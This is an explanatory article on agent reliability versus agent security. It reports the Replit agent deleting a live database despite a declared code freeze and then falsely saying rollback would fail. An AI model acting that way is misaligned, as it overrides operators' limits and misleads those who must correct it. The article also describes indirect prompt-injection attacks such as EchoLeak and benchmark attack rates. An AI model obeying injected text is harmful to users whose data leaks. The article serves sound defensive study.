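# Agent reliability and agent security as separate design goals

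## Two ways an agent can fail: by error and by attack

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools and take actions, such as sending an email or changing a database record, with little or no human approval. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task and limits. Most of the harm an agent can do happens either because it makes a mistake on its own, such as misreading a date or ignoring an instruction, or because someone deliberately steers it into doing harm. Engineers call the first a reliability problem, which they measure by repeating ordinary tasks, and the second a security problem, which they measure by mounting attacks.

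### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. An agent adds other components around the model. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents in May 2026 with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of that guidance, each agent has a model, a stream of inputs, tools, permissions, outside data sources, memory and a stream of outputs.

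These parts work in a loop. The surrounding software combines the operator's standing instructions, the current request and any documents that seem relevant into one long text, the prompt, and passes it to the model. The model returns text. If that text is formatted as a tool command, the software runs the tool with credentials (passwords or access keys) that the operator has supplied, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The credentials limit what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs. Text from strangers ends up in the same prompt as the operator's instructions.

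An airline might deploy an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' emails and attachments, looks up bookings and issues refunds, so it has credentials for both the booking system and the payment system. On Monday, a customer asks for a refund on her flight of 03/04. The agent reads the date as 4 March instead of 3 April and refunds the wrong flight. On Tuesday, a PDF arrives containing a line of text intended for the agent rather than a human reader. It states that the refund rules have changed and that the full fare should go to a new card. If the agent pays, the airline may lose the same amount as on Monday and record the loss in much the same way, but this time someone chose the input in order to cause the loss.

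### A deletion without an attacker

Replit runs a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reported that he lost data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes to the live system and, by SaaStr's own account, had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told him that a rollback to an earlier state would not work, but it did, and Lemkin got his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

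SaaStr offers a firmer explanation than the popular one, which is that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. The agent had direct access to a single database that served both development and the live app, and the platform did not enforce the freeze, which existed only as an instruction to the agent. The "panicked" explanation comes from the agent's own output after the event, and there is no reason to trust it more than the agent's claim about the rollback.

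On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that his staff had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. The company also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but change nothing. Replit's current documentation describes agent sessions that connect to a development database while the published app uses a different one. This separation puts the live data out of the model's reach. That is probably a sounder fix than making the model better at following instructions, which none of these changes did, but SaaStr is right that it still doesn't enforce a code freeze.

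### A leak that needed one

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, where it can read an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security, a startup, found that an outsider could extract that material by sending the employee an email. The email looked harmless but contained instructions for Copilot. When Copilot drew on the email to answer the employee, it could follow those instructions and send internal data to the attacker. Aim published the finding under the name EchoLeak on 11 June 2025, and *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported it the same day.

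Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open a link or a file. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, still assumes that the employee at least occasionally asks Copilot for something during normal work. But the employee makes no mistake that better training could have prevented.

Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the cause was agents handling trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". The attack got around each of the filters Microsoft had put in place. Microsoft said that it fixed the flaw before any customer was harmed, and Reddy and Gujral found no sign that anyone had used it outside research. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in Spain's public register of software flaws, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which therefore reflects what an attacker could have done.

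Repair took longer than at Replit. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers that month. Gruss thought this was very slow, partly because the problem was new and Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain it to them. In 2026 Microsoft published an advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, for another flaw in the same product that let an outsider extract information by injecting commands. Microsoft had already fixed this flaw on its side too.

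Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known case of such an attack causing a real leak from a product in use. That seems too strong. The software developer Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already known from a dozen products, and traced them all to one combination: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The airline's agent has all three, in its bookings, its incoming mail and its replies. This objection applies less to Aim's narrower claim that it found the first no-click attack of this kind on an agent.

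Replit's agent did its damage during ordinary use, and other users with the same set-up might have had the same failure by chance. EchoLeak would hardly ever have happened by chance, because ordinary business emails do not happen to contain wording that gets past several filters in a row. Gruss and his colleagues spent about three months analyzing Copilot to find an attack chain that did. A company could have counted every error Copilot made on years of genuine correspondence without learning about the flaw.

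### Reliability, security and the threat model

Reliability is how consistently, predictably and harmlessly an agent does its task under ordinary variation and accidental faults, with no attacker present. This definition follows *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents under "natural variation and incidental faults" and excludes attacks. One of its examples is the Replit deletion. Natural variation includes two customers wording the same request differently, a database returning its columns in a new order, or the model giving different answers to the same prompt on different runs. A tool that times out is an accidental fault.

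Security is how well an agent keeps to its operator's purposes and protects data and systems when someone is trying to subvert it. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define it as resilience against intentional attacks that preserves confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the data or the agent's behaviour) and availability (the service keeps running).

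No system is secure against everyone, so a claim of security needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can see and change, and how many attempts they have. Lin and colleagues break the problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or misuse it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. For EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral specify an outsider who wants internal files or messages. This attacker has no insider access and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee. The airline would have to assume an attacker at least this capable, because anyone with an email address can write to its agent, read the reply, and try again with different wording. A fraudster may also want other passengers' details as well as money.

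The attack in both cases is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The injection is *indirect* when the text arrives in content the software fetches, such as an email or a web page, rather than from the user. Reddy and Gujral compare it with SQL injection, an older attack in which an outsider types database commands into a form that expects something like a surname. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection because database commands have a fixed grammar and software can keep them separate from data, but free-form language has no such boundary.

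### The checksum and the secret key

Making an agent less prone to mistakes does not necessarily make it resistant to attackers. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number she computes from the message using a public formula called a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). Bob receives a message *m′*, which may differ from *m*, computes CRC(*m′*) and compares the result with *S*. If noise has scrambled the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. With a 32-bit checksum, a thoroughly garbled message passes the check about once in four billion times.

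If an eavesdropper, Eve, is on the line, she can replace *m* with her own message, compute its checksum with the same public formula, and send both. Bob's check will pass every time. A longer checksum would make undetected errors from noise even less likely, but it wouldn't stop Eve, because she can compute the correct checksum for any message. Alice needs a message authentication code instead, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that she shares with Bob. Eve can still change the message, but without *k* she cannot compute the matching code.

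Much the same is true of the airline's agent. Suppose it pays only when the booking reference in an email exists and belongs to the passenger named. This check catches typing errors very well, but it does not stop a thief who has copied both details from a photograph of someone's boarding pass.

The analogy is limited because a message authentication code detects both accidental noise and Eve's tampering, so the example supports only half of the general claim, that protection against accident does not bring protection against attack. For the other half, Lin and colleagues use a medical system that is safe from data theft but still harms patients because of a built-in bias. The remedy doesn't carry over neatly either, because Alice and Bob have a key, while a language model has no equivalent way to verify that an instruction comes from its operator. Developers can label outside text and train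 the model to heed the labels, but this only makes the model tend to heed them, whereas a valid code gives Bob something close to proof that the message came from Alice unaltered.

### Words that overlap

Writers on AI use related terms loosely. SaaStr calls Replit's repairs a "comprehensive security overhaul", although there had been no attack. *Safety* is the least settled term. Lin and colleagues use it to mean the avoidance of unintended harm, in contrast to security. Rabanser and colleagues narrow it to the severity of the damage when an agent fails, and treat it as one dimension of reliability. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, as Lin and colleagues note, widens it to include protection against malicious use.

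*Robustness* means that performance holds up when conditions change, without specifying who or what changes them. Rabanser and colleagues test it with failing tools, altered data formats and rephrased requests. But in their survey of earlier work, they also list prompt injection as a robustness problem.

*Trustworthiness* has a broad and a narrow sense. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses the broad one. It is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now revising the framework. The chapter lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The first three are "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient"; the other four concern accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. NIST defines reliability, safety and security separately. A reliable system performs without failure over a given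 time under given conditions; a safe one does not endanger life, health, property or the environment; a secure one prevents unauthorised access and use. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for the other characteristics but not sufficient, and it lists "inaccurate but secure" systems among the undesirable results. In the narrow sense, an untrustworthy agent is just an unreliable one. Rabanser and colleagues use this sense when they call a system untrustworthy because it handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". An agent could be trustworthy in this sense and still be vulnerable to an attack by email.

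The distinction between accidental and malicious faults is much older than these disputes over terminology. In 2004, Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr published a taxonomy of faults in dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a computer system. It already separated faults that someone introduces to cause harm from those that arise without that aim. Incidents can also be classified by criteria other than intent. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST and two other US agencies issued guidance in October 2026 that distinguishes incidents in which the AI system was the target from those in which it was the source.

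## Reliability: what it is and how it is measured

Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University think nobody can yet apply this definition to agents as it stands. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It can meet any web page, tool or request, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to compute a failure rate. Its working conditions also change as the surrounding software and users do. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *New Paper*, a post announcing their study, that the AI industry lacked good tools for measuring reliability and even a good definition of it.

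As a substitute, the group proposes twelve metrics that researchers can compute today, under four headings that recur in the safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and railways. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when the wording, the data format or the tools vary. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the group's narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. The group leaves out uptime and ease of repair, which engineers traditionally also care about, because those depend on the servers rather than the agent's behavior.

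### Tasks and models

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model ran as an agent on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

τ-bench is a simulated customer-service desk, and the group used its airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, the agent has to follow a written policy, and an attempt succeeds only if the booking database ends up exactly as it should. This is close to the refund agent described earlier. The original set has 50 tasks, but 24 of them have known faults, which Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for that set describes as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. The group used the other 26. Accuracy went up on the cleaned set, and so did most predictability scores, because an agent that is confident of a right answer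 looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, each with one short correct answer. People typically get more than 90% of them right.

The results are online in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the group updated for the final version of the paper. While preparing that version, the researchers found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in a directory they could open and from the web, where in many cases they went straight to a known copy of the answer list. The group blocked these routes and reran the tests. Figures from the earlier preprint, which covered 14 models, are out of date for this reason and for a second reason related to the consistency formula.

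### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and record *p*, the share of runs that succeed. Then:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

Suppose two agents have the same accuracy, 80%, on ten tasks. The first always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the other two, so every task scores 1 and the agent's outcome consistency is 1. The second solves each task four times in five, so every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 and the agent's outcome consistency is 0.36.

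Measures of repeated success also distinguish the two agents. Pass^k is the chance that *k* attempts in a row at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For five attempts, the first agent scores 80%, while the second scores 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For five attempts, the first agent still scores 80% but the second scores 99.97%, so a developer could make the second agent look better by reporting only pass@5.

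Either agent would cost an airline about the same amount of money. But the airline could find out which two kinds of request the first agent gets wrong and send those to its staff. It couldn't do this with the second agent, whose errors aren't limited to particular kinds of request. Two customers with the same claim may also get different answers from the second agent, which could expose the company to legal liability, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

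The preprint's formula would have given the second agent 0 instead of 0.36. It compared the spread of the results with the largest spread possible at that success rate, but it calculated the spread of the results with a formula meant for estimating a wider population's spread from a sample. For pass/fail results, this overstates the spread by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs. Every task with both passes and failures therefore got a negative score, which the software raised to 0. Four readers spotted the mistake.

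Even the corrected score tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds or fails by coin toss should score 0, but with five runs per task it averages 0.2, because chance makes the results on some tasks lopsided. The paper's protocol specifies five runs per task, but the published τ-bench figures are consistent with three. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (26 tasks with three runs each). Five runs each would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. With three runs per task, a coin-tossing agent averages 0.33.

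On that reading, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 means that all three runs agreed on 21 of the 26 tasks. The corresponding score in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is 0.761, or 19 tasks. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, was therefore consistent on two more tasks than a model that is two years older and succeeds about a quarter as often. This supports the group's view that consistency has barely improved, but the comparison rests on only 26 tasks.

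The other consistency metrics concern how the agent reaches its result. One compares how often each type of action occurs across runs, another compares the order of the actions, and a third measures how much cost and time vary. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. For example, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 on GAIA for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their order, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

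The researchers also set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing the next word, to zero wherever the model's developer allowed it. The remaining variation comes from sources such as server load and rounding in the arithmetic. Developers often get better accuracy at a higher temperature, so agents in real use may be less consistent than they were in these tests.

### Robustness

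Prompt robustness is about wording:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ accuracy on the original wording, with a maximum of 1

For each task, a separate model, GPT-4o, wrote five versions with the same meaning in the style of people typing quickly, with abbreviations, typos and fragments. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% when customers phrase things differently scores 0.75 (60 divided by 80).

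Scores on GAIA vary widely between models, from 0.66 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00, but on τ-bench even Claude 3 Haiku scores 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreading a request can do only limited damage when there are few valid actions to choose from, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading can lead to a quite different search. If they are right, a good score in a structured test does not carry over to less structured work.

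The researchers tested robustness to changes in data format by renaming fields, wrapping database replies in an extra layer, and changing "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". The refund agent that read 03/04 as 4 March had a similar problem with a date format. Most models do well on this test, and the lowest score on GAIA was 0.91.

To test fault robustness, the software around each tool call simulates a failure with a probability of 20%. The most common failure is a timeout, followed by server errors and rate-limit errors. The score is again accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, and most models score close to 1. The group finds it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with rephrasing.

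The test may just be easy. In the paper's printed code, the software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first try, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three tries fail about one time in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment ran as printed, an agent would have met an unrecovered fault in only about 2% of its calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disruptions cover a small part of what agents meet in practice and exclude moves to a new database layout or a new version of a tool.

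### Predictability

After each task, the researchers ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Better methods exist, such as inspecting the model's internal probabilities, but the developers of the leading models do not generally give customers access to those, so a typical operator must rely on self-rating.

Calibration measures whether the ratings are right on average, so that tasks rated at 80% succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent gives higher ratings to the tasks it gets right. It is the share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher rating, and guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score combines the two:

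Brier score = 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence as a fraction, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (The usual Brier score omits the subtraction from 1, so that lower is better.)

The two agents with 80% accuracy show why both components matter. If the erratic one rates every task at 80%, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.84, but its ratings don't help an operator decide which refunds to check. The agent that always fails the same two tasks could rate those at 0% and the rest at 100%, and score 1.

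Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models do worse than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest average accuracy of the fifteen models, at 80.0%, but is tied for the lowest average discrimination, at 0.54, which means its confidence barely indicates which tasks it got wrong.

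The Brier score, which alone makes up the overall predictability score, does not seem independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. If a model always gives its average success rate as its confidence, its Brier score improves as its accuracy rises above 50%, even though it gets no better at spotting its failures. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the accuracy is 60.3% and the Brier score is 0.695, compared with a Brier score of 0.844 for GPT-5.5. Always giving the average would have scored 0.761 for GPT-5.2 and 0.837 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.2 did worse than this simple strategy and GPT-5.5 did only slightly better. Higher accuracy alone would account for about half of the difference between the two models' scores.

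### Safety, and why it stays out of the average

For the safety metrics GPT-4o acts as a judge. It reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules. On τ-bench the rules cover exposing other customers' data, cancelling or changing a booking without the customer's agreement, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, and making exceptions that the policy forbids. Compliance is the share of runs with no violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the runs that do have one, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a run has several, only the worst counts. The two combine as:

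safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

GPT-5.5 has a compliance of 0.936 on τ-bench, which means it broke a rule in 6.4% of runs. Its harm score of 0.400 means those violations had an average severity of 0.6. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962. The most common violation across all models is a wrong charge or refund.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average hides rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still score very well. They recommend treating safety as a hard limit, so that good scores elsewhere cannot make up for a decline in safety. In their own data, average safety scores are so high that including them would have considerably raised the overall score of all fifteen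 models.

The safety score is also an average, so the same objection applies to it. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of runs, always trivially, scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that breaks one in 1% of runs, always with the worst consequences, also scores 0.99, but an airline would much prefer the first. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, says that agents commonly have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. An operator should therefore look at compliance and harm separately, and preferably at the worst individual cases. A few dozen runs are far too few to find rare cases. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and no agent benchmark can come close to verifying a rate that low.

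### How far reliability has improved

The group's main conclusion is that accuracy has risen steeply while reliability has improved only a little. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy is 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku and 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while their overall reliability scores are 0.69 and 0.85, respectively. On τ-bench alone, the three models already mentioned compare as follows.

| Metric on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
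|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Safety | 0.551 | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Whether reliability has improved "only a little" depends on how one reads the scale. A weak agent can score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time, so reliability scores can start higher than accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, fails four in five attempts on τ-bench but still has an overall reliability score of 0.70. The rise from 0.69 to 0.85 closes about half the gap to a perfect score, which is not obviously a small improvement.

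The results on GAIA are better evidence for the group's claim. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. The group reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor, although both are more accurate. Google's models vary less between the two benchmarks. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists an overall reliability for Gemini 3.5 Flash of 0.86 on τ-bench and 0.84 on GAIA.

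Larger models tend to be better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones are often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more from run to run. Models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more reliable, though here too accuracy has improved faster than reliability.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of surrounding software, and the authors warn that different software could give different results. The safety scores also depend on a language model's judgement. The tracker has no results for models released after May 2026, and the group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so it is unclear whether the latest models continue the pattern.

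### Other measurements

Repeated-success testing is now used beyond Princeton. Steel.dev's *τ-bench leaderboard*, updated in April 2026, describes pass^k as τ-bench's measure of reliable behaviour over several independent runs, and notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cite the benchmark in their model documentation. It also notes that submitters use different prompts, tool descriptions and numbers of attempts. A pass^k from three attempts is a different quantity from one from eight, so figures from different developers are often not comparable.

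The same model can behave differently depending on which provider's servers run it, and the Princeton study does not separate out this variation. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to the providers hosting a model, measures it. Its *τ²-Bench* page reports a continuing test on the airline tasks of a later version of τ-bench, with the tasks, simulated customer and grading held fixed across providers. The best score on 20 November 2026 was 80.0%, for GPT-5.1. OpenRouter uses the results to decide where to send its customers' requests, which gives it both a commercial interest in the test and a reason to make it accurate.

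*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Recoverability saved the data in the Replit case. The review also notes that test rankings can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the choice of judge, so an agent that ranks higher may only be better suited to the tasks chosen. This is a serious concern for small differences between models on the airline set, which has 26 tasks.

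### Is reliability worth measuring separately?

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as in the example of the ten tasks, so it is useful to measure reliability separately. One objection is that this is redundant because a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, since a model that is right every time is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence. But they say current models are nowhere near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect that to remain so because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

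The τ-bench results give the objectors some support, since most scores in the table rise along with accuracy. The GAIA results give them less, since GPT-5.5 answers 62.8% of the questions correctly with a consistency of 0.61, while a model that answers 25.7% correctly has a consistency of 0.80. The reply also seems likely to hold even if agents become much more accurate. An agent that processes 10,000 refunds a day for an airline and is right 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day, and it matters a great deal whether it can flag them.

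The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be useless, and an agent that tries different routes may get around obstacles that stop a more rigid one. The paper's answer is that users can drop or reweight whatever does not suit them. This is reasonable, but once everyone chooses their own weights, "a reliability of 0.85" no longer has a definite meaning. For refunds, at least, choosing the weights is fairly easy. The same claim should get the same answer every time, and the order in which the agent looks things up matters mainly to auditors.

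An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can tolerate an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. Rabanser and colleagues consider the same assistant unacceptable if it acts alone and its failures are unpredictable.

### Why the study leaves out attackers

None of these tests involves an attacker, although the group counts prompt injection as a robustness problem. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks to future research. They note that an injection could affect all four dimensions at once, and they call developing suitable threat models for agents an open challenge. The group also told the US government, in Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, that agents fail "even without adversaries".

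The way reliability is measured is a further reason to treat it separately from security. Prompt robustness is an average over five rewordings that a model wrote with no adversarial intent, and fault robustness is measured using failures that occur at random with a fixed probability. These averages give almost no information about whether an attacker could find a wording that works, just as years of genuine correspondence would not have exposed EchoLeak.

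The exclusion is not quite complete. Under one of the τ-bench rules, an agent commits a violation if it accepts a false claim of authority without checking, and fraudsters make such claims. In another of the paper's examples, an agent skips an identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real passenger and no harm is done, but the compliance score still records a violation, because someone who had guessed the reference would also have got through.

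## Security: what it is and how it is measured

In a security test, someone chooses the inputs to make the agent fail. The result depends on who that person is, what they know and how long they keep trying, so results based on different threat models are usually not comparable.

### A threat model for the airline's agent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that studies the security of AI systems. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists three security risks that come with putting a language model inside an agent: hostile data, in training or in use; backdoors deliberately built into a model; and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. The airline would probably start with hostile data in use, because any stranger can send the airline such data.

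Its threat model might be as follows. The assets are the money that the agent's payment credentials can move, the passengers' personal details, the bookings, and a working refund service. The attacker is a fraudster who wants a refund paid to their own card or a reply containing another passenger's details. They can send emails and attachments and read the replies, but cannot change the operator's instructions or log in to the booking system. They don't know the wording of those instructions or the names of the agent's tools, but they have read the published refund rules and can learn more from each reply. They can send perhaps a few hundred emails before anyone notices.

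Changing any of these assumptions, such as the attacker's goal, changes what a test result means. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which an attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. By that standard, 8.5% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, but the model took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. The lower figure is relevant to an office worker who relies on an assistant's summary of what it did. At the airline, the higher figure is relevant because the person reading the reply is the thief, who doesn't need to be deceived.

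A test covers only the routes its simulated attacker can access. If it places hostile text only in the body of an email, it doesn't measure how the agent handles hostile text in an attachment, or in a booking's comment field that the agent later reads from the airline's own database.

Attack success rates also depend on what the attacker knows. The competitors could read the whole conversation that preceded their text and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, which is more than the fraudster knows. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems right as far as knowledge is concerned, but the rates are averages over the attempts of 464 people of varying skill, and a specialist would beat the average. The fraudster can also answer the agent's reply, which the competition did not allow. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt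 injection attacks on AI systems* assumes that the attacker has never seen the conversation, so one text must work whatever the conversation contains. A success rate of 5% would therefore be more worrying under Google's assumption than under the competition's.

### Attack success rate and the fixed test set

The usual measure is simple:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempts

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, is an early and widely used way to measure this figure for agents. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each test scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task that the testers have hidden in data the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

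In January 2025 CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* showed how much the measured attack success rate depends on the choice of attacks. CAISI's staff repaired some faulty AgentDojo scenarios and tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. AgentDojo's strongest attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random part of the workspace tasks. They tested these attacks on the tasks they had held back, so that an attack could not succeed merely by fitting the examples. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for.

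The 11% and 81% results came from the same model. A fixed set contains attacks written for earlier models, and developers have had time to train against them. A real attacker can write new ones, so a low score on a fixed set tends to overstate security, especially as the set ages.

An average can also hide which attacks succeed. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger up to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57%, but stealing files succeeded much less often, though it would do far more damage than the email. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was both easy and dangerous. The airline would want separate figures for refunds to a stranger's card and for leaks of passenger data, since it could absorb a few such refunds more easily than one large leak.

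### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 10% with ten attempts and 95% with 300. A 1% attack success rate could therefore describe an agent that is fairly safe or one that is almost certain to be compromised within a week, depending on how many emails the fraudster can send, and each email costs almost nothing.

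Independence here means that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This fails, for example, when some targets are harder than others. An average success rate of 1% may mean that every kind of attack works one time in 100, or that one kind in 100 works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed attack is useless. When CAISI repeated its five tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, fewer than one series in a billion would fail throughout, so some of the attacks must have had almost no chance of succeeding, however often CAISI repeated them.

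Results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, show the same thing over a longer series. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls*, a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan measured a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100, which is far too high.

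In other circumstances the formula gives too low a figure, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A fraudster who reads each refusal and rewrites the next email accordingly improves with practice. Such an attack is *adaptive*, meaning that the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence and revises it after each failure. The operator can also respond, for instance by blocking a sender after three suspicious messages, which reduces the number of attempts but not the chance that each one succeeds. Because adaptation raises the overall success rate and blocking lowers it, it is safer to measure the rate at several values of *k* than to calculate it from the rate at *k* = 1.

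### Two public competitions

Competitions address both problems because participants invent new attacks and keep trying. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a large one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, with 44 harmful behaviours as targets and $171,800 in prizes. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on that competition, separates direct attacks, in which the attacker is the agent's user, from indirect attacks, which arrive in other people's data. Indirect attacks aimed at confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time and direct ones 7.8%. The organisers also tested models on a selected subset of the challenge. The models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours after a single query, and most models came close to 100% after ten. The difference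 between these results and 3.4% shows how much the rate depends on which attempts are counted.

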